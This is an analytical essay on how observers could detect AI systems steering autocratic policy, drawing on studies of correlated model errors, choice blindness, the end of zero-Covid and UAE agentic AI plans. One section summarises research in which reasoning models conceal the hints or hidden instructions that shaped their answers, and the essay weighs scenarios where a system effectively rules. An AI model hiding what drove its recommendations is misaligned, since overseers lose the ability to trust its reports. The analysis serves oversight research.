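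Agencies that use language models can produce consistent policy without all using the same model, because when different models make mistakes, they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In a comparison of 349 models on other questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

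Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

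Different models may make the same mistakes because their developers train them on much of the same public text, and a common misconception in that text can end up in all of them. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives this as one reason why models that failed a question on Colombian law chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted. An autocrat who buys systems from several suppliers so that each can check the others may get much less protection than he expects.

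An outsider who sees two ministries make the same error has only weak evidence that they use the same software. Kim and colleagues found that two closely related Meta models gave the same wrong answer on 97 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 60 per cent for an average pair. A shared wrong answer is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely from closely related models as from an average pair. Ten shared wrong answers would be about 120 times as likely, if the errors were independent.

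Invented details are more revealing than wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. A made-up law needs a number, a date and a title, which can be combined in thousands of ways, so two ministries are very unlikely to cite the same one by coincidence. Copying is still a good explanation, so the observer should check which ministry published first. Documents from before 2022 are also useful, because officials may have been making the same mistake for decades without any software.

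### Following the drafts and the people

The oldest method is to collect every dated version of a document, find when each important passage first appears, and ask who was working on it at the time. Archived web pages help because governments change their sites, and observers should keep their own copies for the same reason. When Atkinson and O'Bryan went back for a 2025 announcement from the Chinese science ministry about research ethics guidelines, the page and both attached files were gone. They also found a page that the Cyberspace Administration had filed under 2024, though its footer gave a publication date in July 2025. Someone may have edited the page later or backdated it.

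An American case shows how much this kind of work can reveal under good conditions. In May 2025 a US government commission under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. It cited more than 500 sources, and NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* found that seven of them did not appear to exist. The report named the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as the first author of a paper on anxiety in adolescents, but she told reporters she had not written it. PolitiFact concluded that four of the seven papers don't exist and that the report misdescribed the findings of the other three.

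The report's links offered more direct evidence of AI use. According to eWeek's *Alleged AI Controversy*, The Washington Post found that some contained "oaicite", a marker that OpenAI's models use internally for citations. The marker is hard to explain unless someone used an OpenAI tool for at least some of the references, but it is much weaker evidence about who or what wrote the rest. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues" and referred the question about AI to the health department, which did not answer PolitiFact.

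None of this shows who chose the policy. The department removed the seven references and said that the substance of the report "remains the same", so the conclusions probably didn't come from those references. NOTUS notes that Kennedy had criticised psychiatric medication for years, so he is the obvious candidate for the source of the passages on that subject. But officials who had taken a conclusion from a machine's draft might defend it just as stubbornly, to avoid reopening a report that the president's team had already celebrated.

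The search for people turned up a different name, Nancy Beck, who heads the chemicals office at the Environmental Protection Agency and used to lobby for the chemical industry. *Industry lobbyists stacked MAHA team* (Borst, 2025) describes a log of meeting invitations that the government released under the Freedom of Information Act. The log shows that Beck was due to meet a handful of other political appointees after hours to develop the report. This is surprising, since the report attacks industry lobbyists' influence on regulation. An invitation doesn't show what she wrote or whether anyone took her advice.

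House Oversight Democrats (2025) wrote to the health department within about ten days of the report's publication to ask how it was drafted and reviewed. Reporters exposed the likely use of AI within days, and a freedom of information release later named one of the people invited to work on the report, but neither established who had chosen each conclusion. An outsider studying an autocracy would lack most of that help. Failing to find a policy's author would therefore be normal, whoever the author was.

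### Other reasons for a single line

A strong ruler can impose one line on every agency. Atkinson and O'Bryan left top-level political news out of their sample from the Cyberspace Administration because it typically consists of speeches by Xi Jinping, which appear word for word on every ministry's site. Those texts have an identifiable author, but a ruler's control is harder to recognise when he gives the order in private and the agencies publish only the results. An observer then has to look for the same demand in what he said before the policy began.

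A central propaganda office can produce the same uniformity while staying out of sight. In Nazi Germany, officials gave journalists daily instructions on what to print and how to phrase it. The journalists were supposed to destroy their notes, but a few kept them, and historians can now match the instructions to the newspapers. Someone who had only the newspapers would have seen editors across the country express the same opinion on the same morning. But a propaganda office may control only the wording. If agencies adopt a new slogan but spend their money as before, the slogan is not evidence of a common policy.

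Guesswork by officials about what the leader wants is harder to rule out, because there may be no single author to find. In 1934 Werner Willikens, a senior official in the Prussian agriculture ministry, told colleagues not to wait for Hitler's orders and said everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer" along the lines he would wish. The historian Ian Kershaw later used the phrase to explain how Nazi policy became more extreme without Hitler having to order every step. Kershaw did not regard Hitler as a figurehead. Officials acted on their own initiative because they wanted his approval, and they would have acted differently if they had thought he wanted something else.

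When officials guess what a ruler wants, their actions are usually less consistent than when they follow an order. They act at different times, try to outdo each other and sometimes guess wrong. Software could make the guesses more uniform. If ten ministries ask the same model what the president would want, they may all get the same answer on the same day, and he may never learn that they asked.

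Agencies may also sound alike just because they bought the same commercial product. The simplest check is to look for the same style outside the government. Liang and colleagues found that machine-written text spread through consumer complaints, company announcements and UN press releases at about the same time, though nobody was coordinating them. If a ministry's new style also appears in private banks' brochures, the product is the likely cause.

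A shared product can affect the substance of policy too. Suppose officials in ten ministries each ask it how to reduce absenteeism and all adopt its first suggestion. The policy then came from a machine and has no human author, but the system still does not rule as long as someone can drop the policy. Turkey took most of its civil code from Switzerland in 1926 and did not come under Swiss rule, because Turks chose the code and could change it.

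The table sets out what an observer would expect under each explanation.

| Explanation | Wording | Timing | Most useful evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ruler imposes the line | Quotations from a speech or order | Agencies follow soon after he speaks | He wanted the policy earlier, and agencies change course when he does |
| A propaganda office sets the wording | Identical phrases, in the press as well | The same day | A leaked instruction, with budgets and enforcement unchanged |
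| Officials guess his wishes | Shared slogans, different details | Spread over weeks or months | Officials compete for credit, and some go too far |
| Agencies use the same product | Similar style on every subject, and among private users | Begins with the purchase and shifts with new versions | Policies still differ from one agency to another |
| Insiders control the system | Similar style and similar recommendations | Shifts when operators or settings change | The line serves whoever can edit the instructions |
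| The system rules | Could resemble any of the above | Could resemble any of the above | Agencies adopt the same details against the ruler's known wishes, and nobody can change them |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A propaganda office may use a commercial product to draft its instructions, and officials may then try to guess which parts the ruler cares about. Small changes of wording, which Kremlinologists used to read closely, are therefore a poor way to choose between them. Following one unusual detail of the policy works better.

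Suppose that six ministries all begin to exempt villages of fewer than 412 people from their new rules. The shared number is unlikely to be a coincidence. The observer should look for its first dated appearance, perhaps in an old census law, a party document or a speech. If there is no earlier source, the observer can ask the commercial models the ministries are known to use where to set the threshold, many times and in different words. If 412 keeps appearing in the answers, it probably came from a model. This test works only on model versions whose training data end before the ministries published the figure, because later versions may just be repeating it.

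Even a clear result would show only where the number came from. The observer can learn who controls it only by waiting until a minister or the ruler wants a different number, then checking which villages still get the exemption.

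## Reversals the ruler cannot explain

Rulers sometimes seem unable to explain their own policies, whereas a minister who wants a different threshold for exempt villages can presumably say why. Suppose the president in the bread example has defended a cap on the price of flour for three years, and then a decree abruptly abolishes it. He gives the press no reason, tells farmers that the harvest was good, and tells foreign bankers that the treasury could no longer afford the cap. A newspaper then publishes figures showing that the harvest was poor.

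The proposed sign is a sharp change in policy for which the ruler gives no reason, a wrong reason, or different reasons to different audiences. Someone who makes a decision normally knows what he wanted from it, what else he considered and what would have changed his mind. If the ruler knows only what was in the summary he was given before signing, someone or something else may have made the decision.

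But a ruler may know his reasons and choose not to share them, or convincingly explain a decision he had no part in.

### The end of zero-Covid

For nearly three years China tried to stamp out every outbreak of Covid-19 with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns, and its leader, Xi Jinping, took much of the credit. *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (Pei, 2023) traces his defence of the policy in 2022. In March he told the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, that "perseverance is victory". In May he said that the party's nature determined the policy, which made doubting it close to disloyalty. On 22 November the government's pandemic task force still promised that the policy would not change. Protests against the lockdowns broke out across the country four days later, and on 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation since the pandemic began.

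Xi barely explained the end of zero-Covid. He appeared in public often in the following weeks, but Pei notes that he never announced the change himself, and the phrase "dynamic zero-Covid" disappeared from official statements.

The reasons given also varied by audience. Senior officials told the public that the virus had weakened, and ISDP's *China's Pandemic Shift* describes official messages that presented the change as a calculated next step. South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid* cites a source who heard that Xi had spoken more personally, saying that the past three years should have been the best of the students' youth and that a new variant was more "flu-like". Beijing has never openly admitted that the protests were a main reason. The Spectator Australia describes a later timeline from the state news agency Xinhua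 that traces the change to a meeting on 10 November, before the protests began.

The end of zero-Covid therefore fits the proposed sign closely, yet Pei can explain it as an ordinary political decision. Manufacturing had shrunk for four months in a row, health spending had risen by nearly 18 per cent in a year, and infections were climbing despite the controls. The party congress that gave Xi a third term had ended on 22 October, so he had less to lose by changing course. Pei thinks the leadership was already planning to relax the controls gradually, and that the protests led it to do so suddenly.

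Pei believes Xi made the decision to end zero-Covid at an unannounced meeting on 27 November. That morning *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, carried a front-page commentary promising to keep the policy, under a pen name it reserves for the leadership's most authoritative messages. The next day's commentary under the same name did not mention zero-Covid. In early December a district party committee in Hangzhou reported that it had studied the "spirit" of an undated Standing Committee meeting. Its description did not fit the last meeting the party had announced, on 10 November, which had reaffirmed zero-Covid.

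These clues suggest that Xi set the pace, but they do not prove it. ChinaSource's *The Collapse of Zero-COVID* argues that local governments took Beijing's signals to mean that the policy would end quickly, rushed to reopen for fear of being left behind, and left Beijing to accept the result. If so, Xi could not have explained the speed of the reopening because officials had chosen it by guessing at his wishes, without help from software.

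Xi had an obvious motive for silence, since explaining the reversal would have meant admitting that a policy he had tied to himself had failed. In Pei's account, any official who had stocked up on medicine beforehand would have seemed to doubt the policy. This could explain why hospitals were unprepared and fever medicine ran short, even if the change had been planned.

The timing of the reversal is better evidence than Xi's silence about it. His government kept the policy until the congress was over and reversed it about five weeks later, when its burdens had become hard to bear. That schedule suited Xi, and an observer who knew his political calendar could have seen this without any explanation from him.

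### How a threshold produces reversals

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) use the end of zero-Covid as an example of "threshold whiplash", in which a state tightens its controls and then abruptly loosens them. They trace such cycles to what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

Suppose a system gives every citizen a risk score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the police act. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of threats the police miss (false negatives) but increases the number of innocent people they stop (false positives). Unless the scores separate threats from innocent people perfectly, every threshold produces at least one kind of error.

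The problem is worse when threats are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are threats. If it is right about 99 per cent of each group, it catches nearly all ten, but it also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Only about one in a thousand of the people flagged is a threat. An interior minister who thinks this is too many arrests can raise the threshold. The figures below for the higher threshold are invented.

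| Threshold | Threats caught | Threats missed | Innocent people flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | About 10 | Almost none | 10,000 |
| High | 6 | 4 | 1,000 |

Then one of the four missed threats sets off a bomb. The minister lowers the threshold again, and the next morning the police stop 9,000 more innocent people, although no law has changed. Their families protest, and within weeks he raises the threshold again. An outsider sees the state reverse itself twice. The ruler may be unable to explain either reversal, because the cause was a change to a number inside a program he has never seen. But the minister controlled the threshold throughout, and the ruler could have dismissed him.

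An observer can check whether each reversal followed an event that made one kind of error more damaging, such as an attack before a tightening or a protest before a loosening. If it did, people reacting to pressure are enough to explain the reversal, though a system instructed to minimise unrest might also adjust its own threshold in response to the same event.

Dated records of a system's settings could show whether a person changed one before a policy reversed. Since March 2022, China has required large online platforms to register details of recommendation algorithms that can sway public opinion, and to update the entries when the systems change. A similar registry for police software could provide such records, but outsiders would be unlikely to see it.

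Insiders can also use a threshold as cover. During the pandemic, Chinese citizens needed a green health code on their phones to travel or enter public places. In 2022, after a corruption scandal at rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. A depositor could not have told from her phone whether a virus model, a software fault or an official had changed the colour.

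Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument fits health codes and police alerts better than the end of zero-Covid. In December 2022 the leadership gave up the aim of eliminating the virus rather than retuning a threshold, and Pei explains the decision without mentioning algorithms. Anastasopoulos and Lian also overstate their case when they say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, it would produce about ten false alarms alongside its ten real threats, which a police force could handle. They argue more convincingly that such accuracy is probably out of reach, because people change their behaviour once they know what the system flags, and local officials give it figures that make them look good.

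### Explaining a choice one did not make

Suppose the president explains the end of the flour cap fluently and with conviction. Psychologists have found that people can give such explanations for choices they never made.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials (13 per cent), and counting those who mentioned it later raised the figure to 26 per cent at most. Independent raters found the explanations for the swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces participants had actually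 chosen. Some participants cited features that only the swapped face had, which could not have been reasons for their original choice. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

The effect also appears with political opinions. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked 113 participants to rate twelve statements that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. While each participant filled in the form, the experimenter secretly prepared a second set of answers favouring the other side and stuck it over the first. This changed an average of 6.8 answers per person. Participants corrected only 22 per cent of the altered answers that they had to justify. For many of the rest, they gave coherent and well-informed arguments against what they had said a few minutes earlier.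 Ninety-two per cent accepted a total score that put them on the other side.

People who described themselves as politically engaged or certain of their views were no better at noticing reversals, so a ruler's self-confidence is not much protection. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) had earlier reported a similar result for moral questions, with 69 per cent of participants missing at least one of two reversals.

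A ruler who picks between drafts resembles the volunteers in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written answers, then sometimes showed them the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They did not report the swap in 91 per cent of the 200 trials where it happened.

People may notice a swap without reporting it. In an experiment in Tübingen, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between photographs. They reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time, but when the researchers later showed them all the pairs, they correctly picked out 84 per cent. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures they said nothing about. Of the ten people who never objected during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it. Johansson, however, told the British Psychological Society that interviews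 after the original experiment had confirmed that participants had not noticed. The Tübingen team used a screen instead of a card trick and gave people five seconds to look at each picture, so both findings may be right for their own conditions.

The dispute matters less to an outside observer than to psychologists. A president may fail to notice that a decree differs from what he wanted, or he may notice and assume that defending it is part of the job. Either way, he gives a convincing account of a decision he did not make. He is probably more likely to do this if he trusts the system. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable.

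These experiments lasted minutes, and little depended on the answers. The results therefore apply better to a ruler's twentieth decree of the morning than to a policy he is known for. Nobody could persuade Xi that he had opposed zero-Covid all along. The shift in political loyalties found in Sweden may not be general either. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the political version in Argentina and found no change in people's voting intentions. Their participants were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they had not noticed the alteration. An observer with many hours of recordings might therefore learn something by noting which decisions a ruler defends less confidently than usual.

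### Reasons that come from the system

The reasons a ruler takes from the system's summary may not be the ones that produced its recommendation. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is a true account, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that points to a particular answer. If the model then switches to that answer, a faithful account would mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises earlier work in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on the hint less than 20 per cent of the time, although they were more faithful than models without reasoning training. Researchers have also cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the answer often stayed the same, so it had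 not depended on the written steps.

The summary that reaches a ruler may leave out even more than the reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of twelve reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint in its preliminary reasoning but not in its final answer in 55.4 per cent of cases, and in neither in another 11.8 per cent. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the influence about two-thirds of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes the same gap, but also reports that models within the same family improved as developers refined their training.

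Planted hints are artificial, and a government's own system might do better or worse than these models. But a hint is a good stand-in for a line that an insider adds to the system's instructions. Suppose an operator tells the system to favour one milling company. The system recommends abolishing the flour cap and gives the president several sensible reasons about harvests and smuggling. He repeats them in good faith, so watching him for signs of lying won't reveal that his account is false.

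Asking the system afterwards may not help. Wu also told fifteen language models that they had preferred an answer they had rejected. Nine of them almost never accepted this while the record still included their earlier reasoning. But when Wu left only the choice in the record, one model, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim in 51.7 per cent of trials, up from 1.5 per cent. If the president asks why the system recommended ending the cap, he may get a good argument for ending it even if the system had recommended keeping it.

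A separate check of the written reasoning can find some errors, but it also raises many false alarms. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own earlier answers in fresh sessions. It flagged all 13 answers in which people had confirmed an illogical shortcut, but also 40 of the other 56.

### Questions that a briefing may not cover

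A ruler's knowledge of the options he rejected is better evidence that he took part in a decision than the reasons he gives for it. If he did take part, he should know what he turned down and who wanted it, and an observer may be able to check what he says against a minister's account or a leaked draft.

An interviewer could use the psychologists' method and ask the president why he kept the cap for army bakeries, when he had in fact rejected that idea. People often let such mistakes pass. They corrected them 22 per cent of the time in the Swedish election study and 56 per cent in the Tübingen experiment. If a ruler who took part in the decision would correct the interviewer at a rate in that range, and one who took no part would do so 5 per cent of the time, which is a guess, then a correction would be 4 to 11 times as likely from the ruler who took part, while letting the mistake pass would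 be only 1.2 to 2.2 times as likely from the one who did not.

This test is weaker when the system briefs the president, because its summary can include a couple of rejected alternatives for him to recite, which may not be the ones it actually compared. A better test is to ask him about proposals that reached him by another route, such as a petition the bakers' union handed him in person.

Unscripted follow-up questions can reveal more than a prepared statement. An interviewer might ask what would have made the president keep the cap, or what he will do if the price of bread doubles. If the price does double, the observer can check whether the state does what he said. But a system can predict most questions and prepare answers, and an aide can pass him a note during the interview. The interview should be in person, since software can now produce video of a leader saying anything. Poor answers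 are much weaker evidence than good ones, because rulers who are fully in control can be old, bored or evasive.

Private conversations sometimes become public years later, through memoirs, archives or leaks. If a ruler gave the same reason in private and in public, that is weak evidence that he understood the decision, since the system may have prepared his notes for both. If he gave the public one reason but consistently told several confidants another, he probably had his own understanding of the decision and was hiding it. Private remarks can also be lies, however, as Truman found with Stalin. Xi's reported remark about a "flu-like" variant adds little, since officials were saying much the same in public. His reported sympathy for the students fits Pei's view that the protests mattered, but the report comes from a single unnamed source.

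Even an honest memoir may be wrong, because a retired president could sincerely remember making choices that the system had made for him. In the experiment in *Self-delivered misinformation*, people who had not noticed that a researcher had altered their answers later misremembered 68 per cent of those answers in the direction of the change. When nobody had altered an answer, they later gave a different one 19 per cent of the time.

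Reasons that the ruler gave before the change are the hardest to make up afterwards. Suppose the president said in January that he would abolish the flour cap once the harvest passed five million tonnes. The harvest passes that mark in August, and the decree follows. He seems to have set the condition himself, so the observer doesn't need him to explain the decree. Xi would have failed this test, because until November 2022 he gave only reasons for keeping zero-Covid. Many rulers who are in control would fail it too, since announcing the conditions for a retreat invites people to push for one.

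The system could have written the January speech and produced the harvest figure that triggered the decree. An observer should therefore look for conditions that the president set before the system came into use and check the harvest against satellite images or the records of foreign grain traders.

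## Fewer people around the systems that matter

The proposed sign is a fall in the number of people who can check, change or replace the systems the state depends on. Suppose the agriculture ministry in the bread example once employed 400 clerks to collect grain returns from the provinces, and a system maintained by twelve people now does this work. An observer who doubts a harvest figure could also ask the clerk who added it up, but only if the ministry still employs that clerk.

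Besides counting grain, the clerks telephoned provinces that sent in unlikely figures. They could delay a foolish order until someone reconsidered it, and an angry clerk could tell a newspaper that the harvest had failed. The older ones remembered how the ministry had got through the last shortage. If the president ever wanted to stop using the system, they could also have run the grain supply with telephones and ledgers. Without them, he can still refuse a decree, but he has nobody to carry out an alternative.

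The autocrat may not miss the clerks, since they could also hold up orders he badly wanted. But an observer is worse off without them, because a ministry with twelve employees has fewer people who might talk.

### Where the clerks' discretion went

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers replaced most of the clerks at two Dutch agencies. It focuses on discretion, an official's freedom to decide how a rule applies to a particular case.

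The officials who awarded student grants once had a great deal of discretion. They judged whether an applicant was gifted and poor enough, estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were doing. They could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The ministry began to mechanise the work in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person looked at the case only if the student objected. Later, students began entering their own data, and the typing jobs began to disappear as well.

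Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, cameras recorded the offence, a central agency's computer sent out a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign. At first the agency did not print its telephone number on the notice.

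Bovens and Zouridis argue that the discretion moved to the people who designed the systems. Designers had to decide what vague terms in the law meant and how the program should apply them. In the student grants program, they built in a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. Because the program handled every student in the country, a designer's odd reading affected far more people than a clerk's, which affected only the files on her desk.

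An autocrat could find this arrangement attractive, since a program won't soften his rules out of pity. But he would depend on the designers to translate the rules faithfully. In the Dutch case, the legislature could rewrite the law and the courts could reject the designers' reading of it. An autocrat with weak courts would have to notice any mistakes himself.

The Dutch cases apply only partly to present-day AI. Bovens and Zouridis wrote about agencies that handle thousands of similar cases under if-then rules, and they left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Language models can also draft answers where the law only lists interests to be weighed, so they may do work that the older programs could not. A designer in 1986 could have pointed to the rule that refused a student a grant. Developers train a language model on examples instead of writing its rules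 one by one, so there may be no such rule to point to. Some of the clerk's discretion may then belong to nobody, which is closer to system rule than anything in the Dutch cases.

### The Emirati programme

The United Arab Emirates is the best-documented case of an autocracy trying to hand office work to AI agents. Nearly all of the documents come from its government or local media, so they are good evidence of what the leadership wants but weaker evidence of what works.

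On 23 April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Sheikh Mohammed said he was acting on the president's directives and that ministers would be assessed partly on how fast they adopted the technology. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* quotes him as saying that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". The official line was more modest by August, when an official at a workshop on using agents for strategy and policy summed up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

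On 18 May the cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase and a plan to train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* divides the services into those for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. Two days later the government launched its first four federal AI agents. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes them as helping staff with procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support.

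On 25 November the cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform for running agents, called FedAI. The strategy aims to at least halve the time needed for government operations and strategy development, and to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's output by 90 per cent (WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026)). WAM, the state news agency, does not explain how the improvement in quality and accuracy would be measured.

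| What the federal government announced | What it had reported by late November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Agentic AI in half of sectors, services and operations by spring 2028 | Four agents that assist staff, and a laboratory for testing new services, opened in October |
| Training for 80,000 employees | A programme launched in May, with nine companies signed up as partners in November |
| FedAI, a shared platform for agents | Cabinet approval and a first group of 17 partners |
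| Mira, an assistant for users of all federal services | Launch planned for March 2027 |

The cabinet's November statement gives no figure for the share of operations converted so far. Most working examples come from individual emirates. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's service platform, TAMM, renews some licences automatically and uses AI to process 95 per cent of requests. "Process" could mean that AI decides the requests or only sorts them. Ajman renewed a trade licence through an AI agent in July, the first such transaction in the country. Dubai's electricity and water authority says it has made 16 of its 21 services autonomous, though 13 of them rely on one framework for reconciling payments.

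There is also little sign of a shrinking workforce. Abu Dhabi says AI lets its employees move about 280,000 working hours a year from routine processing to harder cases. At 1,800 hours a year per full-time employee, that equals the work of about 156 people, in a government that has trained 30,000 people in AI. Khaleej Times' *What changes on Monday morning?* (2026) makes clear that the figure does not represent eliminated jobs.

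Mohamed Roushdy, a technology executive at a UAE finance company, told Computer Weekly (*UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*) that the government could reach its 50 per cent target if it counts services in which AI only assists. He thought trust and accountability problems still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. This seems right, and it means the government could meet its target without giving up much control.

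Some smaller projects near the top of government matter more than licences to the question of who rules. In September the Abu Dhabi Executive Council first used an AI platform to analyse proposals before a meeting and write summaries. The Presidential Court wants to convert 75 per cent of its services to agentic AI, and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs 75 per cent of its operations. The ministry's goals include spending less time on preparing policies and legislation, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. These projects involve selection and drafting, the first two steps by which control could move, in the offices that supply rulers with their papers. Sheikh Mohammed said in May that AI "now helps design programmes and policies" (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*). On the same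 occasion, the minister in charge said his team was still identifying the project's requirements.

Everything known about the programme is consistent with the ruler being in control. The leadership set the target and the deadline and named the people responsible. In April it also renamed a ministerial council, one of the bodies the cabinet's AI adviser was due to join, and told the council to supervise the AI projects (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*). The rule about assessing ministers is the part most likely to cause trouble later, because a minister who rejects a bad agent may lose marks for slow adoption, and the ruler could then not hear about some failures.

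### Losing staff under a president in charge

The American federal government lost far more staff in 2025 than the Emirates have reported losing to AI, and President Donald Trump was clearly behind the cuts. On his first day back in office, he ordered a hiring freeze and a plan under which agencies could hire one person for every four who left (Fox Business' *Numbers show how much Trump has slashed government workforce*). The workforce shrank by 10.3 per cent that year, or nearly 238,000 people, according to Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (2026). A government watchdog counted a loss of nearly 256,000, or 11.3 per cent (Rowland's *Federal workforce shrank by 256,000 in 2025. Deficit barely moved*, 2026).

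The cuts also followed the president's known preferences. The foreign aid agency, USAID, which he attacked early and often, lost 92 per cent of its staff, and the Education Department lost 43 per cent. The Department of Homeland Security, which carries out his immigration policy, lost under 2 per cent. Weingast and Moran looked for the same kind of match between senators' preferences and regulators' cases, but the match is much easier to see in these cuts.

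A president in full control can still make it harder for himself or a successor to check the government's work. Akram (2026) argues in *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left* that the cuts changed the expertise available as well as the size of the workforce. Pew Research Center found that employees with less than two years' experience fell from 16.2 to 10.3 per cent of the workforce, or from about 375,000 people to 214,000. These newer employees would have learned the work from older colleagues before those colleagues retired.

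Agencies can reverse some of this by hiring. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports an outside analysis of people who agreed to resign in return for a period of paid leave. The government's personnel office disputed the findings and said that, on the same analysis, agencies had not replaced about 85 per cent of these people. Headcount alone doesn't show whether the replacements know how to do the old jobs.

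A falling headcount is therefore poor evidence that a ruler has lost control, though it is somewhat better evidence of how hard it would be for him to regain it.

### Counting the people who could take over

An observer needs to know who can change, stop or retrain each important system, where retraining means training a model further so that it behaves differently. Different people may hold each of these powers. Of the twelve people who maintain the grain system, perhaps three can change its targets and two can switch it off, while only the supplier's engineers can retrain it. The president could then have the system stopped, but would need the supplier to have it retrained. The observer should count named people, because "the ministry can intervene" may mean that only one engineer can, and that engineer may be away.

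It also matters who employs them. A president can dismiss a civil servant, but an engineer at a foreign company may refuse his order or follow her own government's. The nine companies that agreed in November to train Emirati officials include five foreign ones, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture (WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026)). This shows where the government goes for expertise, though teaching officials to use agents does not give a company control of the agents. The Emirates also want at least 90 per cent of their agentic models and systems to run on secure government infrastructure. This should make it harder for a supplier to cut off the service, but officials could own the machines without knowing how to alter the model.

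It also matters whether any of these people can work without the system's help. An auditor who asks an agent to find errors in another agent's accounts may be a weak check if both agents make the same mistakes. In a workshop for 50 federal bodies, Emirati officials chose ten areas where they would look for work to convert to agentic AI, including internal audit, legislative affairs and technical support (Zawya's *UAE Government holds agentic AI workshop with participation of 50 federal entities*). If the conversion went far enough, the people who check the systems and those who repair them would all depend on agents. Even the platform that trains employees to use agents will run on agentic AI. The Emirates may well keep people who can do these jobs unaided, but the number of trained staff won't show this, because the courses teach the use of AI tools.

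The last measure is how long a return to manual work would take. Suppose the agriculture ministry needs 400 clerks again, and each experienced clerk can train two others in three months, so the number of clerks triples every three months. If 40 of the old clerks remain, the ministry has 120 after three months, 360 after six and more than enough after nine. If only four remain, it needs fifteen months. Losing nine-tenths of the remaining clerks therefore adds only six months, but if the last four also left, nobody could teach the work. The Dutch student grants agency kept a few officials who could still judge a case because it needed them for objections and appeals. Even a small appeals office may therefore be valuable to a ruler, because its staff could train others.

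People still have to eat during those fifteen months, so the president might keep a system he distrusts. An outage could show whether the ministry's estimate of the delay was realistic.

| Measure | Public traces | What can mislead an observer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can change, retrain or stop the system | Job notices, organisation charts, engineers' online profiles | An official may have permission but not the skill |
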